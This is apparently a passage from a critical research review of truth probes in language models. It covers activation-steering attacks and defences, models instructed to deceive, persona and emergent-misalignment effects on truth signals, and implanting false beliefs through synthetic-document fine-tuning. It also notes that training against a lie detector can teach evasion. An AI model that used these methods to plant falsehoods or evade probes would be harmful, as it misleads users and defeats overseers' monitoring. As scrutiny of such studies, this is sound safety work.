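The experiments on Gemma only partly address the reply. Tiwari and colleagues compared several sets of features with random ones and with the whole truth direction, so their result does not depend on the choice of one vector, but they worked at a single layer. Galeone and colleagues tried several directions, amplified one autoencoder feature up to fifty times and disabled 500 neurons. Their success with code fences confirms that their steering method can work. However, their probe could detect invented entities from layer 5, and they steered mainly at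 layers 20 to 25, so steering at earlier layers might still work.

Ghosh's test projected the directions out, so there was no intervention strength to tune, and it gave similar results in four model families. The models may still hold the same information in a nonlinear form or in a second copy. Suppose a toy model stores truth twice, as (1, 1) for true statements and (−1, −1) for false ones, and answers according to the sign of their sum. Removing the first number changes the sum from 2 to 1, or from −2 to −1, so every answer stays the same even though that number supplied half of the model's evidence. Measuring the sum would reveal this loss, but counting changed answers would not.

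## An attack and a defence aimed at the same signal

If a model stores truth in more than one place, two people who search its activations may find different parts of it. This happened in an experiment by Yocam and colleagues, where an attacker and a defender each trained a probe on the same model. The two probes gave most of their weight to different dimensions (the individual numbers in an activation). The attacker then amplified the pattern typical of false answers, and the defender tried to suppress it. The experiment also tests the claim that the basis for truthfulness is "structurally accessible". If it is accessible in any way that matters to an attacker or a defender, both should be able to change what the model says.

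### Models, data and probes

The team used 600 question-and-answer pairs, half from TruthfulQA and half from HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinations (false content that a model presents as fact). *HaluEval* (2023) explains that ChatGPT wrote the benchmark's false answers and a filter then selected the difficult ones. No humans checked the selected answers in the question-answering part, according to *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025).

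One third of the pairs went to the defender for training, one third to the attacker, and one third to evaluation. Each side fitted a logistic-regression probe to the activation at the last token of the answer. The defender's results at the best layer were:

| Model | Numbers per activation | Best layer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 768 | 6 of 12 | 0.754 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3,072 | 17 of 32 | 0.888 |
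| LLaMA-3-8B | 4,096 | 15 of 32 | 0.898 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 16 of 32 | 0.905 |

The probes worked best near the middle layer of every model. Reading the last token gave an AUROC 0.04 to 0.24 higher than averaging over all the tokens. The team picked the best layer by its AUROC on held-out data, so the figures may be slightly too high.

It is less clear which data these AUROCs come from. *Adaptive Activation Cancellation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from earlier the same month, gives the same AUROCs to three decimals for the three models that both papers cover. But it describes 600 items from TruthfulQA alone, half of them used for training. Probes trained on different data would be unlikely to match this closely, so the two papers probably report the same probes, and at least one paper misdescribes the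 data.

The probes may also have picked up something easier to detect than truth. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, in model-written replies and in HaluEval. Reply length alone detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.69 for Mistral 7B. On Mistral, that matched two of the more elaborate detectors tested, although the best one reached 0.73. Yocam and colleagues report no probe trained on length or wording alone, so it is unclear how much of their 0.90 such clues would explain.

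### Fifty dimensions each

The team kept the 50 dimensions with the largest positive weights in each probe and called them hallucination nodes. Increasing the value of any of these dimensions raises the probe's score.

A large probe weight is a doubtful reason to edit a dimension, though the evidence here comes from grammar rather than truth. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) compared ways of ranking dimensions in two multilingual models, using grammatical features such as number and gender. One ranking used the weights of a linear probe, and another used only the difference between group averages. The ranking by averages was not the best at picking dimensions for a classifier, but when they edited the top dimensions, it found more of those that the model was using.

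The attack moves the attacker's 50 dimensions towards values typical of false answers while the model runs. Like the defence, it requires white-box access and control of the computation. The defence works on the defender's own 50 dimensions, and replaces each value h with

h − α c max(0, h − b)

Here b is a baseline, the 80th percentile of that dimension's values in true answers. The term max(0, h − b) is the excess over the baseline, or zero if there is none. The probability that the answer is false, as estimated by the defender's probe, is c. The constant α is fixed at 0.9. If c is below 0.45, the defence changes nothing.

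Suppose a dimension has a baseline of 1.2 and a current value of 2.0, and the probe estimates the probability of a false answer, c, as 0.8. The excess is 0.8, so the defence subtracts 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576, leaving a value of 1.424. With c fixed at 1, it would subtract 0.72. Scaling by c reduced the unwanted effect on true answers by 33% to 42%.

True answers need that protection because the baseline is only their 80th percentile on each dimension, so a typical true answer exceeds it on about ten of the 50 dimensions. If the probe misclassifies such an answer as false, the defence makes an unnecessary correction.

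The defence can only lower these numbers, and all of them have positive weights in the defender's probe, so that probe's score has to fall, even if the later layers made no use of the 50 dimensions. With no attack under way, one pass lowered the estimated probability of falsehood by 0.006 to 0.026 for false answers, depending on the model, and by 0.001 to 0.008 for true ones. The team calls the ratio of these two drops selectivity. It ranged from 3.3 to 5.9, which is better than the 1.4 to 1.8 the team obtained with its version of inference-time intervention. But the ratio can be high even when the defence has almost no effect, and both drops are tiny. In the companion paper, LLaMA-3-8B's false answers start from an average score of 0.77, and a drop of 0.006 from there is very small.

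### What the overlap means

The attacker and the defender shared between 7 and 18 of their 50 dimensions. To judge whether that is a lot, compare it with two random choices. If each side drew 50 dimensions at random from an activation with d numbers, the expected number in common would be

50 × 50 / d

which is 2,500 / 768, or about 3.3, for OPT-125M.

| Model | Shared dimensions | Share of the 50 | Expected by chance | Ratio to chance |
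|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 18 | 36% | 3.3 (6.5%) | 5.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 7 | 14% | 0.8 (1.6%) | 8.6 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 13 | 26% | 0.6 (1.2%) | 21 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 36% | 0.6 (1.2%) | 29 |

The two probes agreed far more often than random choices would in every model, which counts in the experiment's favour. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) treats such overlap as essential evidence for any claim that a behaviour is located in particular neurons, and criticises earlier work for not measuring it.

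Random choice from the whole activation is a weak baseline, though. The abstract describes the chosen dimensions as "high-variance", and a probe with a penalty on large weights tends to favour dimensions that vary widely, whatever the labels are. Suppose only 139 dimensions varied enough to receive large weights, and each probe drew its 50 from those at random. The expected overlap would be 2,500 / 139, or about 18, which is what the team found in OPT-125M and Mistral-7B. The paper doesn't report a control with both probes trained on shuffled labels, which would show how much overlap arises this way.

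Yocam and colleagues draw their main lesson from the dimensions that were not shared. They call the overlap "an empirical property" of each model's geometry and not something the experimenters set, but it also depends on the experimenters' choices. The attack and the defence used the same method on the same benchmarks, and differed only in their training examples and random seeds. The overlap therefore measures how much of a list of 50 dimensions stays the same when the sample changes. With about 200 training examples for up to 4,096 weights, many different sets of weights fit equally well, and more data would probably make the lists more alike. Tiwari and colleagues saw the same instability when a change in the penalty replaced almost all of a probe's top features. A low overlap therefore does not prove that the signal is stored in separate places.

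### How much of the attack the defence undid

The team measures the defence by its robustness,

ρ = 1 − A(with defence) / A(without defence)

where A is the amount by which the attack raises the attacker's probe score on false answers, minus the amount by which it raises the score on true ones. If the attack raises the scores by 0.12 and 0.04, A is 0.08. If the defence brings A down to 0.06, then ρ is 0.25, and the team would count a quarter of the attack as undone.

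One pass of the defence undid very little of the attack, so the team ran it repeatedly. After each pass, the software searches all dimensions for the 50 with the largest total excess over their baselines and corrects those next. Once the defender's original targets have been corrected, some of the other dimensions the attacker changed should rank among the top 50.

| Model | Undone in one pass | Undone after repeated passes |
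|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 8.2% | 68.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 7.8% | 37.1% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.3% | 33.9% |

In a further experiment with 15 passes, the figures reached 44.5% for Phi-3-mini, 15.9% for LLaMA-3-8B and 38.0% for Mistral-7B.

The team attributes the poor single-pass results to low overlap, since the defender leaves most of the attacker's dimensions unchanged. This can only be part of the reason. Phi-3-mini had the lowest overlap and one of the better single-pass results, while LLaMA-3-8B had nearly twice the overlap and did worst. Even in Mistral-7B, where attacker and defender shared 36% of their dimensions, the defence undid only 8%.

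Repeated passes worked best in the smallest model, OPT-125M, but this may simply reflect its size. It reached its result in five passes of 50 dimensions each, which could have covered up to 250 of its 768 dimensions, or a third of the activation. The same five passes would cover at most 6% of LLaMA-3-8B's activation. A defence that lowers a third of the values will hit many of those the attacker changed, even if the values it lowers have nothing to do with truth. A fair control would apply the same number of corrections to randomly chosen dimensions that exceed their baselines, but the paper doesn't include one.

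The paper describes a "Hydra effect", in which the signal "redistributes" to other dimensions after the defender suppresses the main ones. But editing 50 numbers at one layer leaves the other numbers at that layer unchanged, so any signal the attacker's probe still detects there was already there before the edit, and the defender had not yet corrected it. Later layers could rebuild the signal in response, but the team would have to measure those layers to show it.

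The defence's stopping rule is a more serious problem. The defence stops when another pass improves ρ by less than 0.0001, or when a pass begins to affect true answers more than false ones. But ρ comes from the attacker's probe, which no real defender would have. In their first version, the researchers used the defender's own probe, and the defence stopped too early because that probe couldn't detect progress on the attacker's other dimensions. They present the switch as a correction, but it would be fairer to call the figures in the last column an upper range for a defender who has somehow obtained the attacker's probe and could use it to cancel the attack directly.

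The re-ranking step has a similar weakness because it sums the excess across a set of answers. The whole set is available in an experiment, but a deployed defence would have to collect it from live traffic or rank the dimensions from a single answer, where the attack is much harder to tell from ordinary variation.

The results table also omits the size of the attack, A, for the two largest models. It gives 0.084 for OPT-125M and 0.201 for Phi-3-mini, but has a dash for LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The robustness figures for those two are therefore percentages of an unknown quantity, and undoing a third of an attack means little if the attack was negligible.

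A high ρ also doesn't guarantee that anything is back to normal. A is a difference, so it falls to zero if the scores of true and false answers both rise by 0.12. ρ would then indicate complete success, even though the attack was still raising the scores of false answers as much as before and was raising those of true answers more than before. Comparing the defended activation with the one from an undisturbed run would be a better test, and it would take no extra work in an experiment where the researchers control both the attack and the defence.

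### What happened to the answers

These results are all probe scores. The team also ran one test of whether the models' answers were truthful, using multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Without any intervention, accuracy was between 0.24 and 0.28, while guessing among four options would give 0.25. The defence changed accuracy by at most 0.01. The team concludes that the defence is "inert with respect to output distribution" and sees this as good news because it means the defence does no damage.

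A defence that doesn't change the models' answers also doesn't repair any damage the attack did to them. We can't tell whether there was any damage, because the paper doesn't report the models' accuracy under the attack alone. When accuracy is already near chance, randomly changing a model's guesses would barely lower it, but a strong attack could still lower it further by making the model choose falsehoods consistently. Zhang and colleagues did this with their reversed edit, which cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy to 15.5%.

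Some indirect evidence suggests that the attack had little effect on the models' output in general. The team measured perplexity, a score that is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better, with both the attack and the defence switched on. LLaMA-3-8B's perplexity went from 21.07 to 21.08. Its accuracy on 100 questions from the MMLU exam went from 37% to 34%, a difference small enough to be chance. The best defence of this model left 84% of the attack's effect on the probe in place, so if the perplexity test used a similar setting, most of the attack was still active and the model's predictions hardly changed. Neither test measures how often the model states falsehoods, so both could have missed an effect on truthfulness alone.

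Yocam and colleagues attribute the weak multiple-choice results to their prompt format. They presented each question with only the labels "Q:" and "A:", although three of the four models had been trained for chat. They argue that a chat format would have raised accuracy but also mixed the effects of the prompt with the effects they wanted to measure in the activations. They call the choice "a deliberate scope boundary, not a quality gap", and leave tests of behaviour to future work on chat-formatted models with 70 billion parameters.

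Keeping the format constant is sensible, but the team could have used chat prompts throughout to train the probes, run the attack and test the answers. This would have been more useful because people use these models through chat, and Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions can turn almost 90° when the prompt changes. A bigger model isn't necessary either, since Li and colleagues measured large changes in the written answers of models with 7 billion parameters. Even in the bare format, a decoding method that contrasts early and late layers raised LLaMA-3-8B's multiple-choice accuracy by 0.06 in the team's own comparison, although it lowered accuracy in the other three models.

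In the companion paper, Yocam and colleagues claim that a similar defence improved answers. They tested it, without an attacker, on 100 TruthfulQA questions. LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy rose from 0.29 to 0.33, a net gain of four questions, which they describe as the first consistent positive result in generated text. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell from the same 0.29 to 0.28, but they set that result aside because the starting point was too close to chance. With 100 questions, the standard error of a score near 0.3 is about 4.5 percentage points, so neither change is strong evidence of an effect. In the later paper, LLaMA-3-8B's multiple-choice accuracy was about the same with and without that paper's defence.

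The companion paper also reports an improvement in "downstream accuracy", which measures how well 150 held-out items are classified as true or false, not the answers that the model gives. In the two larger models, the gain of 0.007 amounts to one item. The paper acknowledges that selectivity in the probe's terms "is not predictive of output-level effect", which sums up why the later contest settles so little.

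*H-Neurons* (2025) tested a similar edit. It scaled up neurons that it had linked to hallucination, and models became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context and flatter the user. An earlier study, *Trojan Activation Attack* (Wang and Shu, 2024, first released in 2023), attacked truthfulness by injecting steering vectors into Llama-2 and Vicuna models. It reported that the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative fell by an average of 10.7 percentage points. Some of that drop may come from answers that became less informative rather than false.

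### Removing a direction instead of fifty numbers

Yocam and colleagues propose a successor to their defence that would project out the probe's whole direction v, scaled to length 1, instead of correcting individual dimensions. Other researchers have done this with truth directions. A more thorough version would remove several directions at once. The team corrected individual dimensions because an auditor can match each correction to one weight in the probe, but they recommend projection where robustness matters more than this transparency.

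They expect projection to remove the attacker's ability to exploit dimensions that the defender has missed. It would do so only if the attacker pushes along the defender's direction. Suppose the attacker pushes along another direction a, also of length 1, and the cosine between a and v is k. The projection removes kv from the push and leaves a − kv. Measured along the attacker's own direction, what remains is

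a · (a − kv) = 1 − k²

If k is 0.9, 19% of the push survives, compared with 91% if k is 0.3. The paper reports how many of the top dimensions the two probes share, but not the angle between them, so we can't tell from its results which case would apply. Repeating the projection with more directions would help, but would also delete more of the activation.

Projection also has no baseline or threshold, so it treats every answer alike, whether true or false, attacked or not. If the model uses the removed direction to answer correctly, the defence causes some of the same harm as the attack. Liu projected out a direction associated with errors, and medical accuracy fell by 3.6 points. If the model doesn't use the direction, an attack along it doesn't threaten the answers. Projection is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes, and the only way to find out is to count correct answers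 with and without it.

### What a convincing test would measure

*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) found that some steering methods perform worse than earlier reports had suggested. It asks researchers to state in advance what a model's output must look like for an edit to count as a success. For an attack on truthfulness, the following measurements would be enough to persuade a sceptic:

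- **Accuracy before the attack**, in the prompt format that people use, and well above chance. Questions that the undisturbed model answers correctly are the ones that matter, because only those can be spoiled.
- **The share of correct answers that become false.** Refusals and gibberish belong in separate columns. Judges should go by meaning, not by shared words. In *The Illusion of Progress*, a language model that judged the meaning of 200 answers agreed with human raters much more closely than a word-overlap score did.
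- **The same count after edits of equal size in random directions**, and after edits to equally variable dimensions that the probe ignores. If those do as much harm, the truth signal has nothing to do with it.
- **Fluency and unrelated skills**, on enough questions to detect a loss. A hundred is too few.
- **Results for every model and for unfamiliar topics**, including the cases where the attack failed.

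A defence needs all of that first, since it can't repair damage that nobody has shown. Its success is then the share of the lost accuracy that it restores:

recovery = (accuracy with attack and defence − accuracy with attack) / (accuracy with neither − accuracy with attack)

If an attack lowers accuracy from 80% to 50% and the defence brings it back to 71%, the recovery is 21 / 30, or 70%. Beyond this figure, the evaluation would have to establish:

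- **What the defence costs when there is no attack**, measured by how many correct answers it changes.
- **How well it works without the attacker's help.** The defender has to choose the layer, the strength and the stopping point without the attacker's probe or data.
- **Whether it holds up when the attacker knows about it.** The attackers in the test should include some who used a different method or different data, and some who designed their edit with this defence in mind.
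- **Whether it protects whole replies.** The team's defence corrects each step separately, and the authors acknowledge that a false word, once written, stays in the context and can influence what follows.

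## Changing the signal through prompts and training

Editing activations requires control of the model's computation as it answers, but anyone can write a prompt, and anyone with a copy of the weights can fine-tune them. Prompting and fine-tuning change the activations indirectly. They may change only what the model says, or they may also change which statements a truth probe classifies as true.

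### Instructions to deceive

The simplest way to get a false answer is to ask for one. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, gave seven models factual statements and asked for a reply of "True" or "False". One prompt described an honest assistant and requested a correct assessment, another described a dishonest assistant and requested an incorrect one, and a neutral prompt mentioned neither. On simple affirmative statements, the share of replies that matched the facts was:

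| Model | Truthful instruction | Deceptive instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.5% | 60.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 95.0% | 49.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97.9% | 15.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.1% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97.1% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 93.6% | 59.8% |

A model that obeyed the deceptive instruction perfectly would score zero. Long and colleagues write that all the models readily reversed their answers, but only Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B scored close to zero. Mistral mostly kept answering correctly. Gemma 2 2B stayed near 50% on almost every dataset, the score a model would get by giving the same word every time.

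For the two models that followed the instructions most closely, the researchers trained a probe at each layer to predict the answer that the instruction called for, using the activation just before the reply. Probe accuracy peaked near layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma under all three instructions. The researchers infer that the models keep their factual signal and that later layers switch the output word, though they acknowledge that probing can't establish this causally.

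The probes can't show where the switch happens either. Under the deceptive instruction, the requested answer is always the opposite of the truth, so these probes, like Jayabahu's, may track either one. Long and colleagues also trained a new probe for each instruction, so they didn't test whether a probe trained under the truthful instruction still classifies true statements as true under the deceptive one.

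They also used sparse autoencoders to compare each feature's average strength under the different instructions. In Llama, the averages for truthful and deceptive instructions diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16. In Gemma, the difference was largest at layer 21. The averages for truthful and neutral instructions stayed close throughout, with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

This is good evidence that the models register the instruction to deceive, but weak evidence that the truth signal "flips". Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 on true statements and 0 on false ones, and the instruction reverses this. If half the statements are true, the feature averages 0.5 both before and after, so comparing averages would miss the reversal. The shift that Long and colleagues measured must come largely from something that affects true and false statements alike. The wording is an obvious candidate,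 since only the deceptive prompt contains words such as "dishonest" and "incorrectly".

### Playing a historical figure

A model may also state falsehoods because it is playing someone who believed them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compares falsehoods that a historical figure would have accepted with falsehoods on similar topics that the figure would have rejected. Charles Darwin in 1882 would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both claims are false, so if a persona raises the first claim's score more than the second's, a general drift towards "true" can't explain the difference.

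The researchers wrote 120 statements of each kind for 15 personas and tested mainly Llama 3.3 70B. They induced each persona in four ways:

- a system prompt that described the character
- up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, which never gave the name
- fine-tuning on 300 replies written in character
- Open Character Training, a longer procedure that also trains the model on its own self-descriptions as the character

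With either the system prompt or the fine-tuning, the model answered as the character at least 98% of the time when asked about its name, era or occupation. With 32 questions and answers in the prompt instead, it did so about half the time.

To compare probe scores across models, the researchers put them on a common scale:

calibrated score = (score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

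An ordinary false statement scores about 0 and an ordinary true one about 1. If false and true statements average −4 and 4 before rescaling, a claim that moves from −3 to −1 rises from 0.125 to 0.375, a lift of 0.25. Because fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction, the researchers trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model.

Fine-tuning on replies in character raised the probe's score for the period's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43, compared with 0.86 for claims that are true today and that the character would also have accepted. The false beliefs therefore started at about 0.38, already well above plain falsehoods, before the model had any persona.

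For the two methods that use only a prompt, the paper reports a gap in the probe's raw units, which can't be compared with that lift. Scores generally fell, but less for falsehoods the character would have believed. At layer 56, the gap was 0.86 with the system prompt and 0.46 with the questions and answers. Ghosh's persona experiment also found that a persona shifts the reading selectively, but there the falsehoods the persona would have believed scored as more true.

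The character's identity explains only part of this gap. The gap was 0.88 with the right person's biographical details, 0.67 with other people's, and 0.33 with encyclopaedia facts. These figures are doubtful because they come from layer 30, where, in the paper's own check, a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on statements in chat format.

The behavioural tests are easier to interpret. The researchers had the model assert a false belief in character, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After fine-tuning on in-character replies, Llama defended the belief only 14% of the time. In an example from the researchers' summary, the model playing Darwin withdrew its claim about the aether but stayed in character, explaining that it was not a physicist. When asked questions whose answers depended on the false belief, the model reasoned from it about a third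 of the time.

### Emergent misalignment

For comparison, the same researchers studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad misbehaviour. After they trained Llama on bad medical advice, 6% of its replies to unrelated open-ended questions were misaligned. They then tested 13 categories of statement, including denials of historical atrocities, conspiracy theories and neutral facts.

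| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Lift in probe score | False claims defended | Reasoning consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

A lift of 0.28 is a little over a quarter of the distance between ordinary false and true statements, so the claims moved towards "true" but did not necessarily reach it. In Qwen 3 8B the lift was 0.15. Characters trained with the same recipe and amount of data as the misaligned models showed smaller changes, so the extra training alone does not explain the result.

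The rows aren't fully comparable, though. The lift for emergent misalignment covers only the two categories that moved most (denials of atrocities and praise for the people responsible), while the behavioural figures cover all 13. The paper also describes the 0.124 for character training as a gap between two kinds of falsehood at layer 30, and gives 0.201 for the same gap at layer 56.

Some of the statements, such as one that calls Hitler "a visionary leader", are partly value judgements, so a probe might respond to approval rather than to factual truth. This objection is weaker for flat denials that the Holocaust happened, whose scores also rose.

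The misaligned model defended its false claims 56% of the time but ordinary truths only 35% of the time, so it wasn't simply stubborn. The original model defended truths more often. In some categories, though, the model's behaviour changed a great deal while the probe scores hardly moved, so a small lift doesn't guarantee that a model will give up a false claim under pressure.

### Implanting 24 false facts

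The role-play study takes its behavioural tests from *Believe It or Not*, in which Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model believe 24 falsehoods. These varied in how badly they clashed with what the model already knew.

| Kind of false fact | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | 5 | The Syrian government crushed an uprising in December 2024. |
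| Earlier event | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in August 2022. |
| Subtle technical error | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. |
| Egregious error | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. |

For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with supporting evidence and consequences. They then used three methods to implant the facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time.

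Slocum and colleagues tried three ways to make a language model treat a falsehood as true. The first was a system prompt. Another language model wrote 20 persuasive versions, and the researchers kept the most effective. The second was AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights so that the model gives a new answer about a subject, such as 450°F instead of 350°F for baking a cake. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that presented the falsehood as established fact. The researchers then trained Llama on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

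The researchers first tested generality, or whether the model used the falsehood when nobody asked about it directly. A model given the false fact about cakes might have to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the prompted models and those trained on documents often used the implanted fact, though less reliably when it was egregiously false. The surgical edits usually changed one aspect of the story without affecting the rest.

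AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage here because methods like it work best on short associations, such as changing the capital of France to Rome, so the researchers had to break each story into single sentences before editing. Making many more edits per claim did not consistently help.

The researchers then tested robustness. They told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the error in a text that repeated the falsehood, and had another model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often returned to the truth under this pressure. When told to answer from first principles, the model prompted with the false Kansas claim correctly replied that voters had rejected the amendment. The model trained on documents repeated the invented result, including its 52–48 margin.

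Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. None of the methods they used to extend its reasoning consistently weakened the false beliefs, and the model reversed its initial position in at most about 10% of cases.

Training implanted egregious falsehoods less securely. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as wrong when asked to criticise a text. The probability that the original model assigned to a falsehood also predicted how well training would implant it, and explained close to 60% of the variation on most measures.

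With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, using more kinds of document hardly changed the answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on indirect ones. Adding a notice that a document was false weakened belief only in the egregious facts. But when the researchers trained the model on conversations whose system prompt told it to pretend, the belief disappeared once they removed that prompt. This fits the role-play results, in which a model could learn to speak as a character without adopting the character's beliefs.

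### Two probes for implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether implanted falsehoods looked like real knowledge inside the model, using two kinds of probe that measure different things.

| | Standard probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the falsehood resemble ordinary true statements? | Can any one direction separate implanted falsehoods from truths? |
| Model and layer | Llama 3.3 70B, layer 35 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 |
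| Implanted facts | One per model | 20 false and 20 true in the same model |
| Training data | 200 true and false statements about general knowledge | 59 of 60 topics, leaving one for testing |

The researchers trained the standard probe on statements about what category something belonged to, such as that a named airline was a company. They tested it on multiple-choice questions about the implanted fact, and counted an implant as successful only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the correct answer as false. By this measure, both the prompt and the synthetic documents implanted most facts, but not the most egregiously false ones.

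A prompt that made the model's activations look like belief therefore often failed to make it defend that belief. When the researchers warned the model that it had learned something false, the probe's readings changed more for claims from prompts than for claims from documents. Schouten and colleagues found that truth signals respond to earlier assertions, which may explain this, because the prompt states the falsehood and argues for it. A persona prompt gives the model a character without asserting each of the character's beliefs, which may be why it affected the probe less.

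The adversarial probe is a harder test because its training data include other implanted falsehoods, labelled false. The 20 implanted true facts prevent it from succeeding just by detecting that a claim came from synthetic documents. The remaining 20 topics covered facts the researchers had not implanted. Training on 59 topics and testing on the one left out shows whether the direction also works on a fact outside the probe's training data.

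This probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, including those that contradicted basic knowledge. Among the falsehoods implanted with documents, it missed every one about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The three earlier misses are more surprising, because those falsehoods contradicted something in the original training data, whereas the model had no knowledge of what really happened in the later events.

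Slocum and colleagues describe the missed facts as linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge. Their evidence is that no direction their method learned from the other 59 topics could tell the two apart. A different method, or more topics, might still produce a direction that can.

When the probe does catch a falsehood, the model doesn't necessarily disbelieve it. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to examine what an adversarial probe had learned. Some features responded to false statements, as expected, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to how normal something seemed. The synthetic documents contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have learned to recognise facts presented as surprising.

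### Fine-tuning on wrong answers

Implanting one fact requires a detailed and consistent story. Zolfaghari (2026) studied a cruder form of training in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*. Using five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, Zolfaghari trained one copy of each on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and another on plausible wrong answers. The study does not claim that the second copy retained the right answers.

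A linear probe separated the activations of the two copies almost perfectly. Its AUROC reached 1.000 within the first three layers of the Llama, Qwen and two Gemma models, and 0.9997 in Pythia-1.4B. Before fine-tuning, the best probes for distinguishing correct from incorrect answers reached only 0.72 to 0.84.

The increase alone doesn't show that training on wrong answers created a strong signal of dishonesty. Zolfaghari ran a control with two copies trained on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe also separated those with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00. Any two fine-tuned copies have different weights, and a probe can detect the difference. The direction that separated the control copies had little overlap with the honesty direction, with average cosine similarities below 0.05, so the two signals may be partly distinct.

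The honesty direction transferred almost perfectly to exam questions in every model except Pythia, where the AUROC was 0.91. On paraphrased TruthfulQA questions, however, the AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five models. These results are hard to reconcile because an exam question differs more from the training questions than a paraphrase does. A probe that recognised which copy had produced an activation would do well on the exams, but it should also do well on the paraphrases.

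Zolfaghari then steered the copy trained on correct answers along this direction. The edits pushed activations towards or away from honesty by one or two times the average activation length at that layer, with 60 questions for each setting. Wrong answers did not become steadily more common from one end of this range to the other in any model, which they should have done if the direction controlled honesty. In Llama, 53% of answers were wrong without steering, 78% after an edit of one average length towards honesty, and 80% after an equal edit away from it.

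The sampled replies to steered prompts were often a single word or short string repeated dozens of times. The scoring method measured each reply's similarity to reference answers, so it could label gibberish as right or wrong. Zolfaghari draws no conclusion about whether the direction affects the answers. The choice of layer made a clear result less likely, because every model except Pythia was edited in one of the first three layers, and later computation can easily override or distort such an early edit.

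### Using an old probe on an altered model

A defender may train a truth probe on one version of a model and keep using it after the developer or an attacker trains the model further. The simplest problem is that this training can shift all the scores. Suppose false statements originally average −2 and true ones 2, with a cut-off at 0. If training lowers every score by 3, the averages become −5 and −1. The probe still ranks statements as well as before, but the old cut-off now rejects most of the true ones. The defender could detect the shift by rescoring a set of known facts, then move the cut-off.

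Training can also change the direction of the truth signal. The role-play study compared the original truth probe at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B with probes trained on the altered models. The cosine similarity was 0.82 after fine-tuning on in-character replies, 0.58 after emergent misalignment and 0.40 after character training. Ying and colleagues showed that ordinary cosine similarity can exaggerate such differences.

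The old probe remained useful for some purposes. It detected the shift under emergent misalignment at least as strongly as a new probe did. After character training, it also detected that the period's falsehoods had moved towards "true", but it missed that modern facts the character would have rejected had moved towards "false". A new probe detected this second change. Consistent with this, the trained model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

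Training a new probe doesn't help if the model has come to represent a falsehood as true. Slocum and colleagues trained standard probes on the altered models, and these worked well on ordinary facts but still classified many implanted falsehoods as true. A defender who checked such a probe on known facts would find nothing wrong. The adversarial probe caught more, but it relied on labelled examples of other implanted falsehoods, and a defender wouldn't have these without knowing what an attacker had implanted.

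A lie detector has the same limitation. According to the summary of the role-play study, a model that contradicts itself between two contexts may have adopted a different belief in each and not be lying in either. Training a model against a detector can make it more honest or teach it to evade the detector.

A defender who still has the original weights can compare the original model with the altered one. When Slocum and colleagues compared a small Qwen model before and after training on synthetic documents, the average change in its activations pointed to the implanted subject, even on unrelated web text. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs also often brought out the implanted fact. Both clues depend partly on how the attacker trained the model, and mixing ordinary text into the training data made the trace in the activations fainter. Finding a difference also doesn't show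 that the new belief is false, because harmless fine-tuning changed activations too in Zolfaghari's control.
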